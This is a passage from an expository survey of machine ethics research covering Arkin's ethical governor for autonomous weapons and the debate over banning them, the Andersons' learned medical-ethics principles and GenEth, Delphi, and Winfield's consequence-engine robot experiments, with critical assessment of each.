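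Arkin gave only reasons to be hopeful about robots. A robot need not shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain. It has no fear or anger. Future sensors may see better than soldiers do, and a computer can combine information from many sources faster. Robots might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin cited this as a partial cause of the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot in a team of soldiers and robots could also report violations by anyone. These reasons are sensible, but a calm robot would still kill a farmer if it mistook his spade for a rifle, and the argument compares survey results for soldiers with forecasts for robots.

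Arkin kept the scope narrow. In the conclusion of the project's main technical report, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". In an article on the site of The World (2013), written before his book came out, he proposed using such robots for particular missions, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers. He wrote that they should not replace soldiers one for one or be used where many civilians live, and that he had in mind the "war after next". He later used Allen and colleagues' term "bounded morality" for this restriction.

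### How the governor decides

Arkin built the prototype with two students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe bounds. The software sits between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the motors and weapons that carry them out. It never proposes an attack itself. For each attack the controller proposes, the software works through four steps.

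1. **Evidence.** The program turns sensor readings, maps and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted area" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". It rebuilds this list for every proposal. One of the statements must be that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. **Prohibitions.** The program compares the list with every active prohibition. Some come from the laws of war and stay in force on all missions, while others come from the rules of engagement for one mission. A single match blocks the attack.
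3. **Obligations.** If no prohibition applies, the program looks for an order that requires the attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one it blocks the attack, so the absence of a prohibition is not enough.
4. **Proportionality.** The program searches the available ways of attacking for one that is likely to succeed and does little harm to civilians and buildings. It discards any that would break a prohibition, then compares the expected harm with a limit that depends on the military importance of the target. If every option exceeds the limit, it blocks the attack.

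Let *D* stand for "the robot has identified the target with enough certainty", let *F*₁ to *F*ₘ be the conditions that trigger the prohibitions and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ those that trigger the obligations, and let *L* stand for "some lawful option stays within the limit on harm". An attack goes ahead only if this formula is true:

*D* ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *L*

People must also have authorised lethal force beforehand, and somebody must have accepted responsibility for it. When the governor blocks an attack, the robot returns to its mission and the software reports which rule prevented the attack.

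The design allowed for deontic logic, and Arkin's team cited the 2006 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues, but the prototype used propositional logic, which only combines true or false statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not". "Obligation" and "prohibition" are therefore labels that sort the rules into two lists, and the logic has no operator for either. This is cruder than the Rensselaer approach but avoids one of its problems. An order to attack a convoy and a ban on damaging a hospital cannot produce a contradiction, because the program checks the bans first and they always override orders. However, programmers have to write every exception into the rule itself.

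The governor blocks attacks by default, since one failed check is enough to stop one. If the robot cannot identify the target, *D* is false and the robot does not attack. But missing information about the target's surroundings does not always lead to a block. If the map leaves out a cemetery, nothing in the evidence matches the ban on attacking cultural property, and the attack passes that check.

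The team stated openly that it had made up the numbers for the proportionality step, both the effects of each simulated weapon and the table of acceptable harm. The table had five levels of military necessity. It allowed no collateral damage at the lowest level and "high" collateral damage at the highest. Because "high" was the top category, the table set no upper limit on collateral damage for the most important targets. A real army would presumably write a better table. The prototype showed that a program can apply such a table, but there was already little reason to doubt that.

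### The cemetery and the convoy

The researchers demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulation software. A simulated uncrewed aircraft flew a fixed route over two zones in which it had authority to attack. The researchers set its controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could restrain it. They expected the controller in a real system to have its own ethical constraints.

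In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a permitted zone, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor blocks it because the evidence places the target near a cultural landmark, which matches a prohibition. This result is correct under the rule, but it depended on the cemetery rather than the funeral. None of the rules the team listed for these scenarios mentions mourners, so the same soldiers burying a comrade beside a road might have had no protection.

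In the other scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and the orders require attacks on convoys, so the program moves on to proportionality. It rejects an option that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war protect hospitals. It also has to spare the apartment building, because the deaths there would exceed the limit for a target of this importance. No available option removes all risk to civilians, and the program eventually approves one that damages neither building but could kill the people in the taxi.

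The program worked as its designers intended, and they reported the danger to the taxi themselves. Whether the attack would be acceptable depends on people's judgements of how important the convoy was and how much harm that importance could justify. The team described the military necessity as relatively low when introducing the scenarios and as moderate when discussing the convoy. Such differences matter because the governor would have had to block the attack if the necessity had been one level lower in the table.

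Neither demonstration involved a physical robot or an opponent who was trying to fool the system.

### Telling a soldier from a civilian

In both scenarios, the governor's input already identified the target as an enemy. In the design, the robot's perception system has to make that identification by labelling each target, for instance as a combatant or a non-combatant, and attaching a measure of certainty. If the certainty is below a threshold set by people for the mission, the robot is not allowed to attack, but it can move to get a better look. The team called it "a major assumption" that perception could do this accurately in the confusion of war. Arkin believed that it would eventually be possible, but the project did not test it.

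The threshold is a good precaution if the measure of certainty is reliable. A perception system that assigns very high certainty to a wrong result will pass any threshold. Briggs raised the same problem of false inputs, but the harm here would be much worse than knocking over a tower of cans.

Better cameras would only partly help a robot tell civilians from combatants. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, pointed out that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer very little to turn into code. He gave the example of the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy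 cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. People are even harder to classify, because fighters may not wear uniforms, and soldiers who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight become protected while still in uniform.

Arkin was open about this. His 2010 paper lists target discrimination among several "daunting problems", and he named it again as a challenge in an interview with Zyga (2012), *How to make ethical robots*. The prototype therefore dealt mainly with one of the six premises behind a guarantee, correct reasoning. Most of the danger lay in the premise that sensors deliver true facts, which the researchers had to assume.

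### Sharkey's objections

Sharkey correctly called the governor a "back-end system" that relied entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. Sharkey went too far in adding that it had no inference engine, since the prototype contained a logic interpreter written in Lisp. But the interpreter could only combine statements that other software supplied, and had nothing resembling common sense.

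Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim that do the least incidental harm. The US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". Sharkey wrote that if 200 children were in a school near the target, such software might mean that fifty died instead of all of them. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given what the attack would achieve and whom it would kill.

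The governor answers the hard problem with its table of acceptable harm, but people fill in the table before the mission, when they know nothing about a taxi that might appear during it. Sharkey wanted these decisions made by accountable commanders who know the situation. As Arkin argued, a rule set in advance has some advantages over a frightened or vengeful commander, but it cannot take account of anything that the people who wrote it left out.

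Sharkey's other complaint was about language. He borrowed the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who used it for program names that describe what a researcher hopes for instead of what the program does. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) applies this criticism to another part of Arkin's architecture, a mechanism for "guilt". Guilt here is a single number that rises each time the system registers an ethical violation, for which it depends on human input. In symbols:

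if *V*guilt > *Max*guilt, then no lethal action is permissible

The article suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral term, and that name describes the mechanism better. A robot that loses its weapons after repeated errors is safer than one that keeps them, but the number rises only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed.

Arkin's 2013 paper responds to this kind of scepticism, though it does not mention Sharkey. He wrote that declaring such systems impossible does not make them so, and that with the same attitude we would not have submarines or space stations. He saw no fundamental scientific barrier, though he expected success "not soon and not easily". He largely agreed with his critics on accountability. He held that robots are not moral agents, so a human must always bear the responsibility. The project had also produced a "responsibility advisor", software that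 shows operators before a mission what they are taking responsibility for.

He had a point about declarations of impossibility. Sharkey thought robots might manage some limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within fifty years, and machine vision has improved much faster than that. This is a reason to continue the research, but it does not show that a governor would keep a robot within the law.

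### A steam engine and an army

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Andreas Matthias (2011) objected to the concept of an ethical governor itself, which he considered misleading and dangerous. He argued that the comparison with Watt's steam-engine governor overlooks a conflict of interest between the robot's designer and its operator, which makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposed. There was no such conflict with Watt's governor. A mill owner, for example, wants the governor to work because a runaway engine could wreck the mill. But an army in danger of losing a battle may want its robots to fire when the governor would stop them, and the army controls the governor.

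As a partial safeguard, Arkin's design requires "two-key" permission to change the rules that come from the laws of war, so one officer should not be able to delete them alone. However, the design also lets operators override constraints, and two officers who both want to win could agree to change the rules. "Impossible" may be too strong, since armies sometimes accept restraints that put them at a disadvantage. Still, the governor's logic cannot stop the people who configure it from weakening its constraints.

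Matthias also accused Arkin of confusing laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. In UNODA (2017), a collection of papers from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, Arkin acknowledged that people disagree about the right ethical framework for machines, but held that just war theory provides an agreed basis in the case of war. Relying on it makes the specification much easier to write, because lawyers have already done part of the work. It also reduces the claim from ethical behaviour to lawful behaviour, since a robot that followed the specification perfectly could still carry out a killing that was lawful but wrong.

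### A ban or a moratorium

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) brought the argument to a wider public. The report described the governor in some detail and noted that Arkin himself thought it too early to know whether it would work. It then argued that fully autonomous weapons could not comply with three basic rules of war, because they could not reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, judge whether harm to civilians was proportionate, or judge whether force was militarily necessary.

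Human Rights Watch's best example involves a mother who runs after her two children near a soldier, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier could recognise her fear and their game, but a robot might detect only two armed people and a third person running towards it. Human Rights Watch thought that recognising such intentions requires emotions, which a robot lacks. The example doesn't show this, since a program might learn to recognise a frightened parent without feeling anything. It is still a good test, and Arkin's prototype had no component for handling it.

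Human Rights Watch also distinguished what is lawful from what is right. A robot might lawfully shoot a child who points a gun at it, but a soldier might think of his or her own children and look for another way. It concluded that governments should stop the development of autonomous weapons before humans had no part in the decision.

Arkin answered Human Rights Watch by name in 2013. He considered a ban on autonomous weapons premature, because nobody had yet done the research that would show whether robots could protect civilians better. He also found Human Rights Watch inconsistent, because it had earlier called the use of precision-guided weapons in cities a moral imperative, and he thought the same argument might one day apply to autonomous weapons. Existing law already forbade armies to use weapons that could not distinguish civilians or meet the requirement of proportionality. He doubted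 that anyone could enforce a ban, and recalled that a pope had banned the crossbow in 1139.

Arkin supported a moratorium on deploying the technology until it met international standards. In his counterpoint in the *Communications of the ACM* debate *The Case For Banning Killer Robots*, he extended the moratorium to development. He wanted it to last until researchers had settled whether the humanitarian benefits were achievable, and said he was not averse to a ban if they proved unachievable. He also proposed restricting any future weapons to specialised missions in wars between states, where they would work alongside soldiers and people could override them.

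The two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest, since neither wanted armies to deploy autonomous weapons with the technology of the time. They disagreed over the burden of proof. Human Rights Watch would have ruled out the weapons unless humans kept control, while Arkin wanted to keep the possibility open until research had failed. His moratorium on development would be difficult in practice because it has to allow the research that would end it, and research on a weapon's judgement is hard to separate from development of the weapon.

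### The Army's report and the Parkinson's robot

In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) told the Army in September 2009 that the project had met both its goals, which were to survey opinion on lethal robots and to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller. The report lists prototypes of the governor, the responsibility advisor and the guilt mechanism, with demonstrations in simulation. The team consisted of three half-time graduate students, one undergraduate and Arkin, who spent a tenth of his working time on the project. The project did meet these goals, but they did not include a field trial or a test of whether a robot could tell combatants from civilians.

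The survey results gave little comfort to advocates of autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch later quoted them.

| Opinion | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| It is unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations | 56% |
| Robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers | 66% |
| An autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical | 59% |
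| Robots would make it easier to start wars | 69% |

The typical participant was a well-educated American or western European man in his twenties or thirties with a positive attitude to robots, so these figures do not represent the general public. They are striking partly because one might have expected such a group to be more enthusiastic.

The governor's next use was in health care. In the UNODA collection, Arkin described a version for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. A small humanoid robot intervenes when the relationship between patient and caregiver starts to exceed acceptable bounds, much as an occupational therapist would. The researchers took the governor's rules from occupational therapy manuals.

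The military governor checks what its own robot is about to do and can always fall back on doing nothing. The health-care governor has to monitor two people, and doing nothing may be the mistake. But a false alarm there causes an awkward interruption rather than a death, so health care is a far more sensible place to test how well such rules work. Arkin thought the two uses showed that the governor could be applied broadly. They do suggest that the design is easy to reuse, and developers now put similar rule checkers around AI agents, but reuse is not evidence that the design enforces rules reliably.

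Arkin's 2017 paper describes a similar project by other researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, in which software checks an uncrewed underwater vehicle's mission against ethical constraints while the mission runs. In the reported test, the vehicle had to complete a search while staying out of forbidden areas. This rule is easier to check than a ban on attacking civilians, because a vehicle can compare its position with a boundary on a map.

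Arkin's accounts do not describe any weapon in service that uses the governor. In 2013 he denied that the research offered a "fieldable solution" and called it "baby-steps" towards one. The 2017 paper describes the governor's prohibitions as "ensuring that no laws of war are violated", which, read literally, would be the strongest kind of guarantee. But it also calls the governor a prototype and the field very early basic research, and puts possible battlefield use "a decade or two away". It discusses weapons that already had some autonomy, including close-in defence systems and cruise missiles, but does not say that any of them had an ethical governor.

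Arkin's main argument, that autonomous weapons need only perform better than the average human soldier, has lasted better than his software. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, a later defence of such weapons, keeps the argument but treats parts of his architecture as "already dated".

### Weapons policy up to late 2026

The US Department of Defense issued directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. The directive restricted the development and deployment of certain kinds of lethal robot, and Arkin considered it a "quasi-moratorium". The department revised it in January 2023 but kept the central requirement that commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. An army could meet this requirement for human control without anything like Arkin's governor.

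International talks began soon after the exchange between Arkin and Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts that campaigners launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013, and that a month later the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, Christof Heyns, called for national moratoria. That November, 117 states belonging to the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, agreed to hold an expert meeting in May 2014.

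More than twelve years after that meeting, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have still not begun to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that when they met in Geneva in November 2026, they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, and the talks will continue until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States, and adds that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be legally binding. The talks have so far produced neither the ban that Human Rights Watch wanted nor the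 moratorium that Arkin preferred.

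## Could ethical principles learned from experts be relied on?

Bringsjord's and Arkin's methods both required people to write a robot's rules in advance. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, thought a program could learn part of the ethical code from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. The idea is attractive because experts often agree about a case but can't state the rule behind their agreement.

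The Andersons' claims for the method were fairly modest. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, proposed it "to help ensure ethical behavior of autonomous machines", and a later paper on their robot, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018), uses almost the same words. The 2015 paper also sets the field the much harder task of demonstrating that autonomous systems will not violate people's rights, but it offers the method only as an aid to that task.

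### Four patients and a rule

The Andersons and Chris Armen began with JEREMY, a program that did the "moral arithmetic" of the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action would affect, JEREMY multiplied rough estimates of pleasure, from −2 to 2, and likelihood, set at 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It added up the results for each action and picked the action with the highest total. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) rejected the theory behind JEREMY because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

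They turned instead to W. D. Ross, a philosopher who held that people have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to settle conflicts between duties. The team objected that this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, and wanted a learned rule to settle the conflicts instead.

Their program MedEthEx advises on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health-care worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties matter: to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action receives a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. The program then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It learned from these four cases:

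| The patient refuses | Right action | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| a drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, in the mistaken belief that the cancer has gone | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
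| simple surgery that could transform the patient's life, because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The seemingly simpler method of giving each duty a positive weight and adding up the scores cannot fit these cases. Let *h*, *g* and *a* be the weights for harm, good and autonomy. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4(*h* + *g*), and the chemotherapy case requires *h* + *g* > *a*. Together they imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible if *a* is positive. The ethicists treated a fully autonomous refusal as decisive, which a weighted sum cannot express here.

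The team therefore used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. The program starts with a rule on which every action is better than every other. It raises the minimum scores in the rule until the rule no longer accepts any of the four cases with their actions swapped round. If this excludes a correct case as well, the program adds another clause to cover it. Writing Δ for the difference between two actions' scores, the rule it learned makes one action better than another if at least one of these clauses is true:

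- Δautonomy ≥ 3;
- Δharm ≥ −1, Δgood ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1;
- Δharm ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2;
- Δgood ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2.

Under the rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or cause a severe loss of benefit. The dilemma has only 18 possible cases on this scale. The rule accepts the refusal in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous and in two of the others, and recommends trying again in the remaining seven. An ethicist could check all 18 in an afternoon, so for this one dilemma nobody has to take the rule's verdicts on trust.

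### Reminding a patient to take a drug

The Andersons next applied the principle to EthEl, a system for elder care that decides when to remind a patient about medicine and when to alert an overseer, usually a doctor. They also put the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot, which they described in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). Nao could walk to the patient, bring the medicine, talk and email the overseer. As far as they knew, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to decide what to do.

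Before the robot starts, the overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm and the greatest loss of benefit that could follow from missing it, and how long each would take to occur. The robot uses these to update its scores as time passes. Suppose a patient refuses a drug for joint pain at ten in the morning. With illustrative scores on MedEthEx's scale, in the order harm, good, autonomy, the case might develop like this:

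| Time | Email the doctor | Wait | Difference | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0, 0, −1 | 0, 0, +1 | 0, 0, −2 | Wait |
| 12:00 | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +2, −2 | Wait |
| 14:00 | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | +2, +2, −2 | Email |

By noon the patient is losing some comfort, but the difference for doing good is only 2, and the rule requires 3. By two o'clock the patient is likely to suffer some harm. The difference for harm is now at least 1 and the difference for autonomy is no lower than −2, so the robot emails the doctor.

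The table assumes that the refusal is not fully autonomous. If the patient has thought it through and has firm reasons, waiting should score +2 for autonomy instead of +1. The difference in favour of waiting is then 3, and the robot should wait however great the harm. A single point on one score can therefore determine whether the robot waits or acts against the patient's wishes. MedEthEx got information about the patient's reasoning by questioning a health-care worker. The inputs listed for Nao include nothing about why the patient refuses, and neither does the rule as given in the article. The Andersons assumed an adult, competent patient, but the patient with religious objections to antibiotics was also competent.

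The slides for *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describe a later, more complex version of the robot, with ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication", six actions and seven duties. A program learned a decision tree from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. The tree turns the perceptions into scores, which the principle uses to rank the actions. In the slides' example, reminding the patient ranks first. It scores +1 for honouring commitments, and every other action scores −1 on that duty.

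Ten yes-or-no perceptions allow at most 1,024 combinations. Ethicists could review the robot's choice in every one, which would be a far better check than reviewing a sample, but they would not learn from this whether the robot had perceived a refusal correctly.

### GenEth and the missing pedestrian

Anderson and Anderson (2014) extended the method to any domain with GenEth, a program that builds up the list of duties as it questions an ethicist about cases. If two cases have identical scores but different right answers, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to distinguish the cases by adding a feature or using a finer scale. This is probably the most useful thing about GenEth, because it makes experts state a distinction they had been drawing without noticing.

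The paper's main example is a car that may take control from its driver. GenEth learned a rule from six cases. The rule has five clauses, and an action is preferable if it satisfies any one of them. One clause requires only that the action be better at staying in lane, and another only that it be better at preventing imminent harm to people. Anderson and Anderson correctly describe the rule as "complete and consistent with respect to its training cases", since it accepts all six right answers and none of the wrong ones.

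In a seventh case, which is not in the paper, a pedestrian steps out and the driver swerves into an empty lane. If the car takes control and steers back into its lane, it hits the pedestrian. Taking control is the better action under the first of those clauses because it is better at staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone is the better action under the other because it is better at preventing harm. The rule therefore ranks each action above the other. In the Andersons' scheme, actions that tie are equally acceptable, and the system may choose either.

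An ethicist who thought of this case could enter it, and GenEth would revise the rule. The Andersons expected such refinements and said six cases could not cover everything an assisted-driving system might do. They called the rule's verdicts on untested cases "provisional". Anderson and colleagues had also called part of the generalisation in the MedEthEx paper "somewhat speculative", since the program treats a region of possible cases as safe until somebody supplies a counterexample. The guarantee therefore covers only the training cases, whose answers the ethicists already knew.

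### The ethical Turing test

To test the learned principles more widely, the Andersons devised an "ethical Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. A machine passes if enough of its answers to ethical dilemmas match an ethicist's. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about reminding patients about medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

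This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 60% of the questions were training cases, on which the system was bound to give the answer it had learned. In the driving domain, only two of the eight questions were new. In addition, one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. Without that person, the agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

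The paper's abstract describes the principles as "verified" by this test, which is true only in a loose engineering sense. The test showed only that the rules usually matched a few professionals' opinions about short written dilemmas. Five people cannot represent ethicists in general, let alone patients, and experts who agree may all be wrong. The test also supplied the facts of each dilemma, which a robot would have to find out for itself. The Andersons thought they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethically relevant features clearer. That might well help, but it might also lead the ethicists towards the system's answer, and the situations a robot faces will not be reworded in this way.

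The ethicists disagreed most about whether to try again to persuade a patient who refuses treatment. This was the dilemma used in MedEthEx, and the team had chosen it partly because medical ethicists agree with one another more than other ethicists do. The rule that EthEl used came from the same dilemma.

### Acting only where ethicists agree

In reply to worries about disagreement, the Andersons held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree about what is right. They expected agreement to emerge in many of the areas where people were likely to use such machines, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. They added that autonomous systems were unlikely to be given decisions about medical treatment.

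This is a sensible restriction on what people build, but it is harder to apply inside a machine that is already working. The learned rule compares scores and does not measure how many ethicists would endorse the result, so it handles contested cases in the same way as easy ones. The Andersons suggested that a future version might attach a degree of certainty to each clause, based on the size of the majority of ethicists who supported it. Even then, if the robot does not email the doctor in a contested case, the patient goes without the drug and nobody knows.

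### Delphi and the crowd

Delphi, a system that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in October 2021, drew on a much larger and less expert group. A user typed in a situation and a neural network replied with a judgement, such as that the action was wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper on the project, reports that the training data contained 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They came from existing datasets labelled by crowdworkers, who do small tasks online for pay, and the team left the labels unchanged.

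Jiang and colleagues reported that human judges rated Delphi's answers up to 92.1% accurate, against 52.3% for OpenAI's GPT-3 without such training. This figure can't be compared with GenEth's 88%, because the questions and judges were different. It is also too low to rely on, since a system that is wrong 8% of the time makes 80,000 mistakes in a million answers. People who tried Delphi online soon found some very bad mistakes. A few extra words could reverse a verdict, and Delphi judged even genocide acceptable if it made everybody happy.

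Zeerak Talat and others made a more basic objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They argued that even if the network learned its data well and did well on new examples, its answers should resemble a poll of the people who labelled the data, and no one could reasonably expect it to do more than "mimic the population the data was collected from". They thought the name Delphi, which alludes to the Greek oracle, suggested a general sense of ethics that this kind of training could not provide.

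They were right about what the training does, and the same point applies to the Andersons' programs, which imitate a handful of ethicists. But anyone can read GenEth's clauses and look for a missing pedestrian, while Delphi's neural network can't be read this way, so people had to find its faults by trying one question after another. Delphi's advantage was that it could take a situation in ordinary English, whereas GenEth needed an ethicist to score it first.

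Delphi's developers did not claim to guarantee its behaviour. They called its judgements descriptive, meaning that the judgements reflect what people think and not necessarily what is right, and they warned visitors to the website not to take its answers as advice. The criticism therefore applies more to how they presented the system, including their description of the data as a "moral textbook customized for machines", than to any promise about its behaviour.

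### Later work on both approaches

By 2018 the Andersons had their elder-care robot running in simulation and on a physical machine. They had long argued that a robot with an explicit principle could justify its actions by citing the relevant clauses and cases. But Liao, Anderson and Anderson acknowledged in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) that the current version could not explain why it took an action, because much of its knowledge was only implicit. They proposed a formal system of arguments to supply the explanations. The Andersons' published accounts describe prototypes. They more than once narrated EthEl's day among the residents of an assisted-living facility, but that scenario is imagined.

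Other researchers took up the technique. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) uses inductive logic programming in customer service, where a company's code of ethics contains words such as "honesty" that are too vague for a program to apply. The system starts with the parts of the code that are clear enough to write as rules and learns the missing, more detailed ones from conversations with customers.

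Jiang and colleagues' 2025 account of Delphi in *Nature Machine Intelligence* describes a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States, and acknowledges that the system has limited cultural awareness and is prone to pervasive biases. It also suggests combining learned judgements with explicit moral rules, and takes its framework from the philosopher John Rawls. The Andersons had also started from Rawls in 2006, going back and forth between cases and principles, but their cases involved four patients, whereas Delphi used 1.7 million judgements.

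## What happened when ethical robots were tested in the laboratory?

To prevent harm, a robot needs to predict what will happen if it does nothing. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, thought until 2014 that nobody could build an ethical robot. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), he recalls that he changed his mind when he realised the necessary software already existed. Roboticists routinely test control programs in a simulator before running them on a real robot. A robot with a simulator inside it could test each possible next action before taking one.

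Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, called this component a consequence engine. They claimed only that a robot with this engine can "sometimes" put itself at risk to keep a second robot from harm, and they offered their experiments as a proof of principle. They added that the robot was not ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept.

### Choosing between a fall and a collision

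The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it. Every half second it goes through the same loop:

1. It takes in the current positions and headings of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. It simulates the robot carrying out one possible action while the other person keeps moving as before.
3. It scores the outcome for the robot and for the person. A score of 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fatal fall.
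4. When it has simulated every action, it applies a rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller.

Suppose a person is walking towards a hole without noticing it, and the robot has four options.

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the person |
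| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action that is least unsafe for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the robot takes the action with the lowest one, 4, and moves ahead right even though this leads to a collision. With nobody else around, it would have turned left or stood still.

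Winfield and colleagues noticed that this resembles Asimov's First Law, including the clause about allowing harm through inaction. But a collision may injure the person too, which the same law forbids. The scores settle this conflict, and they are easy to get wrong. A bump scored 4 for a healthy adult might break a frail person's hip. The table also treats the fall as certain. If there were a 70% chance that the person would notice the hole in time, the expected score for standing still would be 3, lower than the 4 for a collision, and the robot would do better to leave them alone.

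How the robot combines the scores also matters. Under the 2014 rule, the robot ignores its own score once the person's safety is at stake, whereas Winfield's 2025 account also describes the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. In this example both methods select the collision, which totals 8, while the other actions total 10 or more. But if saving the person meant destroying the robot, the scores would be 4 and 10, for a total of 14. Standing still totals 10, so a robot that added up the scores would let the person fall.

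### One robot to save, then two

The researchers tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A second e-puck stood in for the human. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole.

The researchers had programmed the hole into the ethical robot's world model, and an external camera system tracked both robots, so the ethical robot did not have to find the hole or the proxy human with its own sensors. The simulator needed more computing power than an e-puck has, so it ran on a laptop that communicated with the robot by Wi-Fi. It ran about 600 times faster than real time, which gave it 300 simulated seconds in each half second. Looking ten seconds ahead limited it to testing about 30 actions, and looking twenty seconds ahead would have cut this to 15.

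In the first trial the robot was alone, and it steered around the hole to its goal every time. In the second, the proxy human headed straight for the hole. The robot left its course, intercepted the proxy and then carried on to its goal. It succeeded in every run, though the paper does not give the number of runs.

The rescue worked because the proxy's collision avoidance made it turn away when the robot came close. A person might step around the robot and fall in anyway. The engine's predictions also relied on the proxy moving in a straight line, which was nearly true of an e-puck.

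Having found that the robot worked, the researchers made its task harder. They added a second proxy human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| Proxies saved | Runs |
|---|---|
| Both | 3 |
| One | 16 |
| Neither | 14 |

The robot usually had time to save one of the two proxies, but 14 times it saved neither. The videos showed that it "dithers". It started towards one proxy, turned almost immediately towards the other, and lost so much time that it reached neither. Its successes depended partly on luck, because small differences in starting positions and times sometimes led the engine to detect one danger before the other, which settled the robot's choice.

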